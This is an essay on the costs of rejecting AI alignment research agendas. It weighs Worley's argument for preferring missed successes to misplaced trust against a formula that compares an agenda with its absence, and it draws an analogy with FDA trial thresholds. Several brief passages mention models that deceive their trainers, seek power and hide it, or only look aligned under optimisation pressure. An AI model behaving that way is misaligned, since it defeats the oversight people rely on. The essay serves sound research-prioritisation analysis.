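# The costs of rejecting alignment research agendas too readily

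## What it means to reject an alignment agenda

AI alignment is the effort to make an AI system reliably pursue what its designers or users intend. It is hard because developers train a large neural network on text and on feedback about its answers, rather than programming its aims directly, and must then examine its behaviour or inner workings to find out what the training produced. According to the essay *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), more capable models have so far also been better aligned on several measures, including how well they follow the written specification for their conduct, but the gains are too small for the higher stakes that come with greater capability.

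A research agenda is a sustained line of work based on one idea of how to achieve alignment or check for it. Researchers working on debate, for instance, have AI systems argue against each other, betting that true claims are easier to argue for than false ones. Others use sparse autoencoders to split a model's internal activity into components that a person can interpret, hoping to find signs of deception among them.

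No laboratory or funder can pursue every such idea, so people reject agendas all the time. Rejecting an agenda means withholding people, money, computing power or attention from it, either by formal decision or because common opinion has turned away from it. Gordon Worley, a writer on alignment, has argued that people should lean towards rejection, since missing a method that would have worked is a smaller disaster than trusting one that fails. How good that advice is depends partly on how rejection happens in practice and on what counts as an error.

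### The agendas on offer

Arb Research publishes a yearly catalogue of the field. The latest edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, covers the twelve months to the end of November 2025 and sorts the work into about 70 agendas, with some 800 links to papers and posts. The 2024 edition had about 300 links and the 2023 edition about 200, but much of the increase comes from more thorough searching, and Arb estimates that the field itself is growing by around 20% a year. The count of 70 is too high for alignment in the narrow sense, because the catalogue also includes other technical safety work, such as tests of what models can do and protocols for getting safe work out of a model that might be hostile.

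The boundaries between agendas are partly a matter of taste. Arb's *Methodology* page describes an agenda as "an abstraction spanning multiple papers and organisations", and Arb groups work by similar methods, similar aims, or who leads it and who works with whom. The resulting agendas vary widely in size. The largest, which Arb names "iterative alignment", is the routine work of nudging a model by optimising its output. By Arb's estimate it occupies more than 500 full-time staff, mostly in company teams. "Brainlike-AGI safety", which tries to work out which brain circuits produce human social instincts and borrow from them, has between one and five, and Arb lists a single funder. One person changing jobs could end brainlike-AGI safety, while probably no single decision could end iterative alignment.

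These figures are rough. Arb's staff spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information. A reader from the company AE Studio found that the catalogue's entry on its research gave invented titles for three real pieces of work and cited a critique that did not seem to exist. These errors are a reason to check any single entry before relying on it, but they affect the overall count less.

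### Ways of dropping an agenda

Funders do much of the choosing between research agendas, mostly by naming the work they want. In 2025 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which also paid for Arb's catalogue, offered $40 million across 21 research areas. The Alignment Project of UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists specific questions, such as which choices of training algorithm or network architecture make a model more likely to behave helpfully or deceptively. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets out priorities for the whole field, under headings such as risk assessment and verification. These lists don't explicitly reject anyone, but researchers whose idea fits none of the headings have to find money elsewhere and may never hear an objection that they could answer.

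The result is that work is spread unevenly across problems. Arb took thirteen core problems from a list by the researcher David Dalrymple and guessed which of them each agenda would help with if it succeeded. The *Orthodox Problems* page lists 29 agendas for the danger that goals learned in training will go astray in new situations, three for the danger that somebody else deploys an unsafe superintelligence first, and none for the worry that any plan good enough to solve alignment might be too complicated for people to check. These counts don't show whether there are good reasons for leaving that last problem alone.

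Laboratories drop agendas by moving staff and computing power. In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a four-year project to learn how to control systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Laptop Mag's *A year ago today, OpenAI launched a bold four-year plan* (2024) recounts that the project ended within a year, and Arb Research found no named successor in 2025. Research on its ideas continued, however. Arb still counts between 2 and 20 people working on one of them, using weaker models to supervise stronger ones. An agenda can continue after a project ends, and the end of a project is much easier to observe than the end of an agenda.

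Public criticism is the most visible way to reject an agenda, and the reasons behind it can be thin. In an earlier edition of its catalogue, Arb cited a comment by Adam Gleave, who heads the research organisation FAR AI, as a critique of "guaranteed safe AI", which seeks mathematical guarantees about what a system will do. Gleave doubted that the ambitious version was tractable and felt that the more tractable work avoided the hard parts of the problem. A reader commenting on *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* asked Arb to remove the citation, saying that Gleave's comment gave no details and was "mostly just vibes". Arb still listed Gleave among the agenda's critics a year later. Arb also remarks that technical critiques are somewhat rare, which suggests that many agendas lose support without anyone writing down what is wrong with them.

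Individual researchers also choose between agendas, partly on the basis of advice. One of Arb's stated purposes is to show new researchers their options along with the standing criticisms of each, so a newcomer may learn of an agenda and the case against it together. Some advice covers whole styles of work. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Daniel Paleka urged researchers to delay engineering-heavy projects because AI may soon automate them. Fashion also affects which agendas attract researchers. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* reports the view of Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, that the older conceptual approach to alignment failed to recruit people who thought in the mainstream machine-learning way. Even managers may have less say over what people work on than outsiders suppose. Arb quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying, "I very rarely get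 to have anybody work on anything."

Arb Research's catalogue has a section called the "Graveyard" for agendas known to be inactive. In 2025 Arb put three entries in it: "Adversarially Robust Augmentation and Distillation", the "science of evals" (the study of how to test models well), and roughly half of the work of Meta's laboratory FAIR. Arb separately listed eight organisations and agendas that were active but published no technical safety work that year. It checked most of the entries on both lists with the people involved.

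An agenda can become inactive without being refuted. Arb cites no finding against any of the three agendas it lists as inactive, and people stop work for many reasons, such as the end of a grant or a better offer. An agenda's status can also change. *Appendices to the live agendas*, which accompanied the 2023 edition, had a Graveyard of seventeen ideas that seemed to be dead, several with question marks. One was the quantilizer, an AI system designed to pick at random from among its better options rather than always taking the best, which makes it less likely to exploit a flaw in its instructions. Another was the automatic generation of hypotheses about what parts of a network do. The 2025 edition has live entries for both kinds of work. Debate was also in the 2023 Graveyard, but only because Arb thought it had been renamed.

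### Four outcomes, and a fifth

An agenda either would or would not lead to a method that works, and people either pursue it or reject it. This leaves aside how anyone would know whether it would work.

| | It would have worked | It would not have worked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **People pursue it** | They gain a working method | Recognised failure, or false positive |
| **People reject it** | False negative | They save the effort |

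Three of the cells are simple, but the top right one contains two very different events. In a recognised failure, researchers pursue an agenda, see that it does not work, and lose the time and money they spent on it. In a false positive, people trust a method that does not align an AI system, and the more powerful the system is, the larger the loss could be.

The start-up AISafety.com is a small example of a recognised failure. Its founder left a software job to work on AI safety, and in *Retrospective* blames the company's end on the rapid progress of language models and the usual troubles of start-ups. The company was based partly on a theory that the weaknesses of GPT-3, an early language model, showed that such models generally could not reason strategically, which would have changed estimates of when they become dangerous. The founder now describes the theory as falsified, and in the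 discussion under *Retrospective* regrets only that the company did not fail faster. Nobody deployed an AI system because of the theory, so its being wrong meant only that a few people spent part of their working lives on it, and they came away better informed.

For an agenda that does not work to become a false positive, two further things have to go wrong. The failure has to escape notice, and then somebody has to act on the mistaken belief. As a product of chances:

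P(false positive) = P(it does not work) × P(nobody notices) × P(somebody relies on it)

Each chance here assumes that the earlier events have happened. For example, an agenda might have a 90% chance of not working. In the worst case for the last term, somebody relies on every method whose failure goes unnoticed. Then, if testing catches 95% of failures, pursuing the agenda leads to misplaced trust 4.5% of the time and to a working method 10% of the time. If testing catches only half, misplaced trust rises to 45%. These numbers are invented, but they show why "this will probably not work" is an incomplete argument for rejection, because misplaced trust is ten times as likely in the second case even though the agenda is equally likely to fail in both.

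The last term in the product marks the difference between pursuing an agenda and relying on it. Pursuing an agenda means doing research on it, while relying on it means deploying an AI system because of it. A laboratory could study debate for ten years without releasing a model on the strength of a debate, and a funder could support that research while insisting that no one release anything on that basis. Someone who demands very strong evidence before relying on a method can therefore accept much weaker evidence for pursuing it. Research can still do harm in other ways, but the catastrophe in the top right cell can occur only if someone also decides to rely on the agenda.

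In some cases, making the first decision also makes the second. Iterative alignment is the clearest example, because the teams doing it train the models their companies sell, so each improvement goes into use almost immediately. Arb Research lists the approach's assumptions, including that models will not easily deceive their trainers on the first attempt. A company that ships such a model is relying on assumptions like this one, whether or not anyone there has decided to. Brainlike-AGI safety is at the other extreme, since it is not close to being used in any deployed system. It would be odd to hold it to the same standard of proof as iterative alignment, and even odder to hold it to a stricter one.

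The column headings are also a simplification, because whether an agenda "works" depends on how hard alignment turns out to be. Arb labels many agendas by the case they are meant for. Reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour is meant for the average case, while reverse-engineering a network's algorithms is meant for the worst case, in which models seek power and hide it well. Arb describes directly adjusting a model's internal activity partly as one more layer in a set of partial defences. A critic may be right that such a method would never contain a superintelligence, but rejecting it for that reason could still discard a useful layer.

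### When an agenda counts as vindicated

Vindication should mean later evidence that the stated grounds for rejecting or neglecting an agenda were wrong on a point that matters to its aim. Agendas sometimes come back after people have written them off, but a return alone doesn't prove that the rejection was a mistake. A claimed case of vindication has to pass three tests.

First, somebody must have rejected or neglected the agenda for a stated reason, because otherwise there is no judgement to check. Gleave's comment is a borderline case, since "not tractable" could turn out to be false, but Gleave didn't indicate which obstacle would have to be overcome. This strict test leaves out agendas that failed because no one had heard of them. Those may be just as great a loss, but they are evidence about which agendas get attention, and we can learn little from them about whether critics judge well.

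The second test is whether those grounds proved wrong. Suppose critics say that a skilled liar would beat an honest opponent in an AI debate, and debate later spreads because it is cheap to run. Its spread doesn't show that the objection was wrong. If an agenda returns after its supporters fix a fault that critics pointed out, the critics were still right, and may even have helped.

Third, the later success has to bear on the agenda's original aim, and popularity alone is not enough. The 2023 Graveyard lists "oracle AI", a system that only answers questions, and "tool AI", a system that people use as an instrument and that does not act on its own. Arb noted in *Appendices to the live agendas* that the first was hardly dead, since nearly everything about language models now came under it, and that the second more or less described a language model plugged into a particular interface. Both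 ideas are now widely used, but their supporters proposed them as ways to keep a powerful AI system safe by limiting what it does. The wide use of question-answering systems does not show that those limits would hold, and developers have since turned the same models into agents that act on their own.

Even a list of cases that passed all three tests would not show how often critics are wrong. If the list had five agendas on it and critics had rejected ten in all, half of their rejections would be mistakes. If they had rejected two hundred, the figure would be 2.5%, which most people would call excellent screening. Calculating the error rate requires the number of agendas that critics rightly rejected, which nobody knows. One could instead ask what share of all workable agendas critics rejected, but that requires counting the workable ones they kept, and for most agendas nobody yet knows whether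 they are workable.

The missing cases also wouldn't be a random sample. Supporters of a revived agenda have every reason to tell its story, while an agenda that deserved to be dropped leaves a few old posts and no one who cares to write its history. This makes critics look worse than they are. There is also a bias in critics' favor, because outsiders can't tell an agenda that would have worked, but was never taken up again, from one that would have failed.

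The Graveyards cannot be used to estimate how many rejected agendas would have worked. Arb warns that it mostly captures work that is already clear enough to write a paper about, and that leaving out a paper or a researcher "is not strong negative evidence about their relevance". At least three of the seventeen ideas in the 2023 list (18%) had an active counterpart in 2025, namely quantilizers, automatic hypotheses about networks, and debate. But these three are still being researched and are not known to work, and debate had only changed its name, so it had not been rejected. Finding out which of the other fourteen would have worked would require doing the research.

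## The argument for preferring missed successes to misplaced trust

Gordon Worley's case for leaning towards rejection does not depend on how often critics are wrong. It depends on what each kind of mistake costs, which makes it attractive in a field where nobody can count the mistakes. The fullest version is by Worley (2019), in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, a revision of Worley (2018), which had the same title. Both versions concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly everything a human mind can. In numbered form, this error-asymmetry argument runs as follows:

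1. Somebody will build AGI eventually.
2. The result will very likely be either an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, or an enormous benefit, with little in between.
3. Researchers who dismiss an alignment method that would have worked lose comparatively little, because safe AGI merely arrives later.
4. Researchers who trust a method that does not work may build unsafe AGI by accident and lose almost everything.
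5. Unless they become better judges, researchers can make fewer errors of one kind only by making more of the other.
6. So, other things being equal, they should accept more false negatives in order to have fewer false positives.

The fifth premise comes from the theory of statistical testing, where a stricter threshold accepts fewer false results but rejects more true ones. Better judgement would reduce both kinds of error, but Worley thinks this is hard to achieve because it depends on the error rates of individual researchers.

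Worley doesn't quantify the asymmetry, but suppose that trusting a bad method is 1,000 times as bad as missing a good one, and let p be the chance that a method works. Trusting it has the lower expected loss only if p is greater than 1,000 × (1 − p), so p must exceed 99.9%. If the ratio is only ten to one, the threshold is still 91%. If the ratio is astronomical, as the fourth premise suggests, hardly any method could pass.

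### Believing in a method and pursuing it

That calculation is about trusting a method. In the paper's introduction, Worley likewise describes a false positive as "believing an alignment scheme will work when it won't", but the abstract describes it as "pursuing research programs that will unexpectedly fail". Researchers can pursue a programme without relying on it, and the enormous loss in the fourth premise comes from building AGI on a mistaken belief. In the abstract, Worley therefore draws a conclusion about what to research from premises that support a conclusion about what to believe. Worley also suggests that researchers can reduce false positives by trying fewer of the ideas they think unlikely to work, which is again advice about research.

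In a later summary of the paper, Worley wrote that the danger lay in failed attempts to build aligned AGI, which might release an unaligned one. If "pursuing" a programme means trying to build AGI with it, then pursuing it does involve trusting it, and the two descriptions nearly coincide. But the argument then covers far fewer decisions than the abstract suggests. A grant for brainlike-AGI safety does not pay for an attempt to build AGI, and neither does most of the funding for the work in Arb's catalogue.

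The word "unexpectedly" also matters, because it leaves out any recognised failure that the researchers saw coming.

### Choosing assumptions by the harm they would do

Most of the paper is about how to apply the preference. Worley starts with simplicity, because a plan that depends on fewer conditions has fewer ways to fail. Worley's first version compares a method that depends on five variables with one that depends on four. If each condition independently has a 90% chance of holding, the first method works 59% of the time and the second 66%.

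Some assumptions can't be removed, however. Worley attributes this to epistemic circularity, the old philosophical problem that nobody can reliably know anything without already reliably knowing something else. Researchers therefore have to take a few things for granted, and they can't properly assess how likely those things are to be true. Worley proposes choosing these assumptions by how likely they are to produce false positives if wrong.

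One such assumption concerns moral facts, meaning true statements about what people ought to do. People's values conflict, so an AGI that serves them needs a way to settle the conflicts, which moral facts would provide. Realists hold that such facts exist, anti-realists deny it, and sceptics leave the question open. For each position, Worley asks what would go wrong if designers built it into an AGI and it were false.

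Suppose there are no moral facts, but a realist AGI has adopted the Golden Rule as one. Alice wants to be the only person who eats cake, and Bob wants to be the only person who eats pie. Both could easily have what they want. But the AGI reasons that Alice cannot really want cake for herself, since she doesn't want others to have it, and it reasons the same way about Bob and pie. It overrides both wishes because of its false belief that the Golden Rule is a moral fact.

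Suppose that the Golden Rule is a moral fact and the AGI is anti-realist. It notices that Alice and Bob both value fairness and adopts fairness as its norm. Letting both of them eat everything and letting neither eat anything are both fair, but only the second fits the Golden Rule, so the AGI may choose wrongly. It will still tend to come close to the moral facts, because they would have influenced the human values it learns from. A sceptical AGI could start from fairness and move to the Golden Rule if it found reason to. Worley concludes that scepticism carries the least risk of a false positive and realism the most.

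The order seems plausible, but the example is an easy one for the method because one of the options is to leave the question open, and an assumption that commits to so little can hardly be false. The AGI would still need norms from somewhere, though, and Worley's first version concedes that scepticism makes alignment harder to solve. The stakes are also low, since Alice and Bob can lose only their dessert. The example shows that a wrong assumption can serve people badly, but it doesn't show one leading to catastrophe, which is the reason for preferring false negatives.

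### When the safer assumption leaves nothing that works

Worley's other case is whether AGI will have a mind, meaning conscious experience. People can align a mindless AGI only by changing its algorithms or shaping its behaviour. If AGI has a mind, they could also use what Worley calls philosophical methods, which work on how it understands the world and what it values. These methods will fail if AGI has no mind, whereas the others should work either way. The rule about false positives therefore favours assuming that AGI will be mindless.

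Worley rejects that assumption because of Goodhart's curse, which combines two effects. Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. In colonial Hanoi, for example, the French authorities paid a bounty for rat tails, so rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed. The optimiser's curse is that whoever picks the best-looking option tends to pick one they have overestimated, even if their estimates are unbiased on the whole. If someone scores ten equally good methods with normally distributed random errors, the top score will on average be too high by about 1.5 standard deviations. Together, these effects mean that the harder people search for a system that looks aligned, the less its appearance is likely to match how aligned it actually is.

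Engineers conduct such a search when they keep whichever changes to an algorithm look best, as does an AGI that watches people and keeps the model of their values that fits best. Worley infers that both approaches will reliably fail, and that researchers must accept the higher risk of false positives and design for a conscious AGI.

Worley accepts here that caution can go too far. The rule favored the assumption with fewer false positives, but Worley overrode the rule because following it would probably have ruled out every method that could work. The words "other things being equal" allow for this exception, but it is a large one. An agenda that will probably fail can still be the best one available if its safer rivals have almost no chance of working.

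The exception is more convincing than Worley's use of it. The 2018 version reached the same conclusion, but it used Goodhart's curse only against behavioural methods. It dismissed algorithmic methods because symbolic AI, in which programmers write the rules by hand, had proved too complex to work. The revision dropped the argument about symbolic AI and applied the curse to both kinds of method. Neither version explains why philosophical methods would avoid the curse. Somebody would still have to judge whether the AGI's values had improved, and would presumably keep the changes that seemed to help. Deciding when the cautious options are hopeless also requires knowing which agendas can work, and the error-asymmetry argument was appealing because it seemed not to require that knowledge.

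### Ranking whole approaches

Worley later applied the method to three broad approaches to alignment:

- Ambitious value learning means building an AI that learns what people want and gives it to them.
- Iterated distillation and amplification starts with an AI that works together with people, so that the combination is more capable and better aligned than the AI alone. Developers then build a new AI that matches the combination, and repeat the process. Worley counts debate as a member of this family.
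- Normative embedded agency means giving an AI norms for making decisions, chosen so that whatever it decides serves human interests.

Worley judged ambitious value learning the least likely to produce a false positive and normative embedded agency the most likely, with iterated distillation and amplification in between. Like value learning, iterated distillation and amplification has to infer what people care about, but it is riskier because the system may also optimise for other things as it grows more capable. It is safer than normative embedded agency because it moves in small steps and people can stop and check after each one, whereas designers of a normative agent might have to predict a long chain of consequences in advance. To check the ranking, Worley also compared its two ends directly. A normative agent leaves more room for error than value learning because it needs norms for every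 decision, not just a norm for learning values.

Worley had doubts about this analysis. It was not very specific, and a critic could say that it attacked straw versions of each approach. Nobody was likely to try normative embedded agency on its own. Worley mainly aimed to demonstrate the method, but did believe that value learning was safer than iterated distillation and amplification.

Worley counts the chance to stop and check in favour of iterated distillation and amplification when comparing it with a normative agent, but not when comparing it with value learning. An approach with an extra danger and an extra safeguard is not obviously riskier. The comparison with value learning is also somewhat mismatched. *What is ambitious value learning?* presents the approach as a way to define the behaviour people want, and for that purpose allows "hopelessly impractical schemes", perhaps with infinite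 computing power. Such a definition is some distance from a deployable system, so its risks are hard to compare with those of a training procedure.

The most serious difficulty comes from Worley's own paper. The top-ranked approach, an AGI that infers human values by watching people, is one of the two examples that Worley had argued would reliably fail because of Goodhart's curse. A list ordered only by the risk of false positives can easily put such an approach first.

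### Security mindset

Worley presents the preference for false negatives as support for an older policy, which Eliezer Yudkowsky set out in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a dialogue between a philanthropist and a computer security professional. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), known for its theoretical work on alignment, published the piece.

The professional begins by noting that a program that accepts one kilobyte of input has about 10^2400 possible inputs. If 10^100 of them make it misbehave, a random input has a 1 in 10^2300 chance of being one of these, so nobody will ever find one by accident. Somebody who understands the program and wants to break it may still find one. In the dialogue, the search matters more than the enemy, because any process that selects strongly for particular outcomes can push a system into states its designers never imagined.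 This is close to Worley's worry about Goodhart's curse.

MIRI distinguishes ordinary paranoia, which means imagining attacks and blocking them, from security mindset, which also means guarding against mistakes in one's own assumptions. An ordinarily paranoid programmer might encrypt the password file and hide the key somewhere else, or even use seven keys in seven places. If a thief had an independent 10% chance of getting each key, the chance of getting all seven would be one in ten million. But a thief who can read the whole disk gets every key at once, so the real chance could be close to 10%. It is better to store only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled version that can be used to check a login but not to recover the password, because the system then no longer depends on keeping the file secret.

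The AI example in the dialogue follows the same pattern. Designers should make an AGI suspend itself after a set amount of improvement until a programmer has checked the result, rather than guess how fast it could improve itself overnight. The sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, treats the case as particularly serious when a system is so novel that its builders have to invent their own best practices, and AGI would surely be such a system.

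Someone who thinks this way will reject many agendas that others would keep. Researchers often defend a method as one more layer of partial defence, and the seven keys show how such layers can all fail together. MIRI accepts extra layers but wants a main defence that is supposed to hold by itself. Simply counting assumptions is also a mistake, according to the dialogue, because it is "better to use two true assumptions than one false assumption".

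Worley summarises security mindset as expecting an environment that is trying to produce unsafe AGI. In MIRI's terms, that is mostly ordinary paranoia, and Worley's own method of choosing assumptions is closer to the deeper skill that MIRI distinguishes from it. Under either definition, the standard applies to systems that people are going to run. It gives a bank an excellent reason not to rely on an untested cipher, but that is a poor reason for researchers not to study the cipher.

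### The debt to *Astronomical Waste*

The claim that delay matters little compared with catastrophe goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003). The paper begins by arguing that delay causes enormous losses. If humanity could eventually settle the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, then each second of delay loses more than 10^13 possible human lives. If computers could run human minds, the figure is about 10^29.

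Bostrom then argues that whether humanity settles space matters far more than when, because galaxies last for billions of years. If a settled supercluster produced value at a steady rate for a billion years, a delay of 10 million years would lose 1% of the total. The expected loss would be the same if humanity's chance of success fell from 100% to 99%. Bostrom estimates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth more than 10 million years of delay, and concludes that utilitarians should in practice aim to minimise existential risk. On this reckoning, losing ten years by rejecting a good agenda is about as bad as adding a millionth of a percentage point to the risk of existential catastrophe.

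Worley's third premise is then true by a huge margin, provided that rejecting a working alignment method only causes delay. But such a method contributes to safety, which Bostrom's argument ranks above speed. If rejecting it raises the chance of catastrophe, Bostrom's argument counts just as heavily against rejecting it.

The exchange rate also depends on counting people who may never exist. Bostrom noted in 2003 that speed matters much more on a "person-affecting" view, which is concerned mainly with present people and those who will exist anyway, because present people will die while they wait. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) works this out for people alive now. In its simplest model, they have an average of 40 years left, or 1,400 if superintelligence goes well and cures ageing. Launching it immediately would then give them a higher life expectancy than never launching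 it, as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%. When people can choose the launch date, the best delay is usually less than ten years, except where the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly.

About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.75% of the world's population. If aligned superintelligence would prevent those deaths, and only the number of present people who die matters, then avoiding one percentage point of extinction risk justifies about 16 months of delay. Bostrom's 2003 estimate, which counted potential future lives, was 10 million years. Few people hold the person-affecting view so strictly, and Bostrom does not endorse it as a complete account. The *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* post notes that an analysis aimed at minimising existential risk might never get written. Haggstrom, a mathematician, calls the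 paper's case for speed abhorrent in present circumstances. Still, the gap between the two estimates shows how much the case for accepting delay depends on whose lives are counted.

Another challenge concerns the claim that outcomes are either wonderful or catastrophic. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues against it, partly because different groups may divide the future's resources, with some using their share well and others badly. One example is a world government that would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to zero but make the future 5% worse. If the best future has a value of 1, expected value falls from 0.99 to 0.95, so minimising existential risk is the wrong choice. Bostrom has also written that the concept of existential risk is less useful if outcomes vary continuously. This only partly weakens Worley's fourth premise, because a superintelligence that kills or permanently disempowers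 everyone is still close to the worst case. But some alignment failures may be partial, and the harm from trusting an imperfect method would then be far from total.

### What the conclusion requires

As advice about which agendas to reject, the error-asymmetry argument needs all of the following to be true:

- Alignment failures are mostly total. The more of them lead to a flawed but tolerable future, the lower the standard of proof should be.
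- Pursuing an agenda often leads somebody to rely on it before anyone has noticed that it does not work.
- Rejection reduces misplaced trust overall. A company that would have released a model on the strength of debate may release it anyway on the strength of something weaker, and in that case rejecting debate has prevented nothing.
- There is no cheaper way to avoid false positives. Better tests can catch more bad methods without throwing out the good ones, and a rule against early deployment leaves research alone.
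- The agendas that survive strict screening have a reasonable chance of working.
- Delay is cheap. The argument depends on this more than on anything else, and it requires the world to wait in reasonable safety until somebody finds another method. Worley's first premise makes that doubtful. If somebody is going to build AGI anyway, they may do it before the replacement arrives, which is why critics reply that the right degree of strictness depends on the chance of a good outcome without the agenda.

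## When inaction carries its own risk

When Worley summarised the error-asymmetry argument on a forum, one reader replied by imagining a research programme with a 1% chance of producing friendly AI (an older name for aligned AI) within ten years, a 1% chance of producing unfriendly AI, and a 98% chance of producing nothing. The reader argued that whether the programme is worth running depends on what will happen if it produces nothing. If somebody else will probably build friendly AI in fifteen years, the programme mostly puts that good outcome at risk. If they will probably build unfriendly AI instead, the programme might prevent it, and there is little left to lose. People who avoid small risks of disaster are therefore assuming that things will probably go well anyway.

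The reader also noticed that if there are only two outcomes, as Worley more or less assumes, the size of the stakes doesn't affect which choice is best. The best choice is whichever makes the good outcome more likely.

### Comparing an agenda with its absence

The same reasoning works for any agenda. Let q be the baseline chance, meaning the probability of a good outcome if nobody pursues the agenda in question. Pursuing it can end in three ways:

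- With probability s, it yields a method that works, and developers adopt it.
- With probability f, it yields a broken method, and developers trust it (a false positive).
- Otherwise it yields nothing that anyone relies on, and the chance of a good outcome is still q.

Pursuing the agenda also uses up effort. Let k be the opportunity cost, measured as the probability of a good outcome that the same effort would have added in its next best use. Suppose for now that adopting a working method guarantees a good outcome and that trusting a broken one guarantees a bad outcome. Then:

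P(good outcome if people pursue it) = s + (1 − s − f)q − k

Without the agenda the probability is q, so the gain from pursuing it is:

Value = s(1 − q) − fq − k

The factor 1 − q multiplies s because a working method helps only if things would otherwise have gone badly, and q multiplies f because a broken method does harm only if things would otherwise have gone well.

If k is small enough to ignore, people should pursue the agenda when s/(s + f) is greater than q. This means that if developers end up relying on the agenda's method, the chance that it works has to be higher than the chance that things would have gone well without it. Equivalently, s/f has to be greater than q/(1 − q), which is 9 when q is 90%, 1 when q is 50%, and 0.25 when q is 20%.

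A false positive loses q and a false negative loses 1 − q, so a false positive is q/(1 − q) times as bad. For it to be 1,000 times as bad, q has to be about 99.9%. Anyone who thinks the gap is that large is assuming, perhaps without noticing, that the world is almost certainly safe without the agenda. Worley makes much the same assumption by treating a missed method as a delay.

Consider an invented agenda with s = 2%, f = 1% and k = 0.1%. Setting the value to zero gives the baseline chance at which it breaks even:

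q = (s − k)/(s + f) = 1.9/3 ≈ 63%

If q is above 63%, the agenda does more harm than good, and if q is below 63%, people should pursue it. Suppose someone invents a test for the methods the agenda produces. The test catches 80% of the broken ones, which cuts f to 0.2%, but it also wrongly fails 10% of the good ones, which cuts s to 1.8%. The break-even point rises to 1.7/2, or 85%. A funder who thinks q is 75% should therefore reject the agenda without the test and support it with the test, even though the test makes the agenda slightly less likely to deliver a working method.

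| Baseline chance (q) | s/f must exceed (ignoring k) | Value without the test | Value with the test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 9 | −0.8 points | −0.1 points |
| 50% | 1 | +0.4 points | +0.7 points |
| 20% | 0.25 | +1.3 points | +1.3 points |

The values are in percentage points of probability. In the bottom row the test makes no difference, and at any lower q it would do harm. The test removes four times as much from f as from s, but when things will probably go badly anyway, a lost success does more than four times as much harm as misplaced trust. So a bad enough outlook weakens the case for strict tests as well as the case for strict rejection.

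### What the formula leaves out

The assumption that a method guarantees either success or failure is too strong. Suppose instead that a working method gives an 80% chance of a good outcome, because people can still misuse an aligned system, and that a broken one gives a 10% chance, because some failures are survivable. Without the test, the invented agenda's break-even value of q then falls from 63% to 53%. If a working method does guarantee success, but a broken one still leaves a 30% chance because it is only one of several layers of defence, the break-even value rises from 63% to 73%.

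Nobody can measure s and f, so they are guesses, but only their ratio matters when k is negligible. Someone may be able to judge that an agenda is twice as likely to produce a working method as a broken one that people trust, while having little idea how likely either is. But k is negligible only for agendas with a decent chance of leading somewhere. If s and f were both twenty times smaller, at 0.1% and 0.05%, the same k of 0.1% would cancel the whole benefit even if q were zero. Many agendas probably deserve rejection for this reason, without any argument about catastrophe.

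The value of f also depends on who uses the agenda's methods. The reader who replied to Worley thought that competent researchers who seriously assessed a design could usually tell whether it was safe, so the danger came mainly from builders who didn't realise that the problem was hard. If so, the people most likely to adopt a preference for false negatives are careful ones who would probably have caught the mistake anyway, while the careless ones carry on. This probably overrates careful people, who may be overconfident too, but it is a reason to ask who would use a method before deciding how dangerous it is to develop.

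The baseline chance also depends on what happens to the other agendas. A funder might consider thirty agendas one at a time and reject each because the other twenty-nine will probably be enough. If that funder pays for most of the field, the other twenty-nine will not exist, and the baseline chance assumed in each decision was too high. A small funder can therefore be right to reject doubtful agendas even when the same rule would be wrong for the whole field.

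### The same trade-off in drug approval

Drug regulation puts numbers on this tradeoff. Approving an ineffective drug is a false positive, and rejecting an effective one is a false negative. A regulator could eliminate false positives by rejecting every drug, but the usual standard for a clinical trial allows an ineffective drug a 2.5% chance of approval, and the trial is usually large enough to give an effective drug about an 80% chance. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, point out that these conventions came largely from manufacturing, where wrongly rejecting an item does far less harm than wrongly rejecting a cancer drug.

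They replaced the fixed standard with a Bayesian decision analysis. They started with a prior probability that a drug works and estimated how much each kind of error would harm patients' health, both during the trial and afterwards. They then looked for the trial size and approval threshold that together minimized the expected harm. To be cautious, they assumed that every ineffective drug also has harmful side effects. They did the calculation for 25 of the leading causes of death, using American data for 2010 to estimate the severity of each disease.

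The best false-positive rate turned out to vary widely:

| Disease | Best false-positive rate |
| --- | --- |
| Pancreatic cancer | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 16.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 8.1% |
| Prostate cancer | 1.2% |

The conventional 2.5% significance threshold is about eleven times too strict for pancreatic cancer and twice too lenient for prostate cancer. These figures come from the working paper. The later journal version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), uses the same source of disease data.

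Severity has the same effect here as a low q. Only about 1% of patients with the most advanced stage of pancreatic cancer survive for five years, and there was no existing therapy to fall back on, so they lose little by taking a useless drug but may lose their only chance if a good one is rejected. Even so, the best rate for pancreatic cancer is far below 100%, so the analysis supports adjusting the strictness of a test to the patient's prospects, but not skipping the test.

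Montazerhodjat and Lo also note that one can run the calculation backwards, starting from a regulator's threshold and working out what costs would justify it. This is useful for alignment too. A critic might concede that an agenda is four times as likely to produce a working method as a broken one that people trust, and still want to drop it. Unless k is large, this critic must believe that q is above 80%, and it is fair to ask why.

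The comparison with medicine is imperfect in several ways, most of which should make people more cautious about AI. Regulators can test a drug on thousands of volunteers and withdraw it if it goes wrong. No one can run trials on a thousand superintelligences, and it may be impossible to withdraw a bad one. A dying patient who takes an unproven drug mainly risks their own life, whereas a company that relies on an unproven alignment method risks everyone's. Doctors can use survival rates to estimate a patient's outlook, while q is a matter of opinion. Finally, people are building AGI on purpose and could in principle stop, whereas a patient can't choose to stop a cancer.

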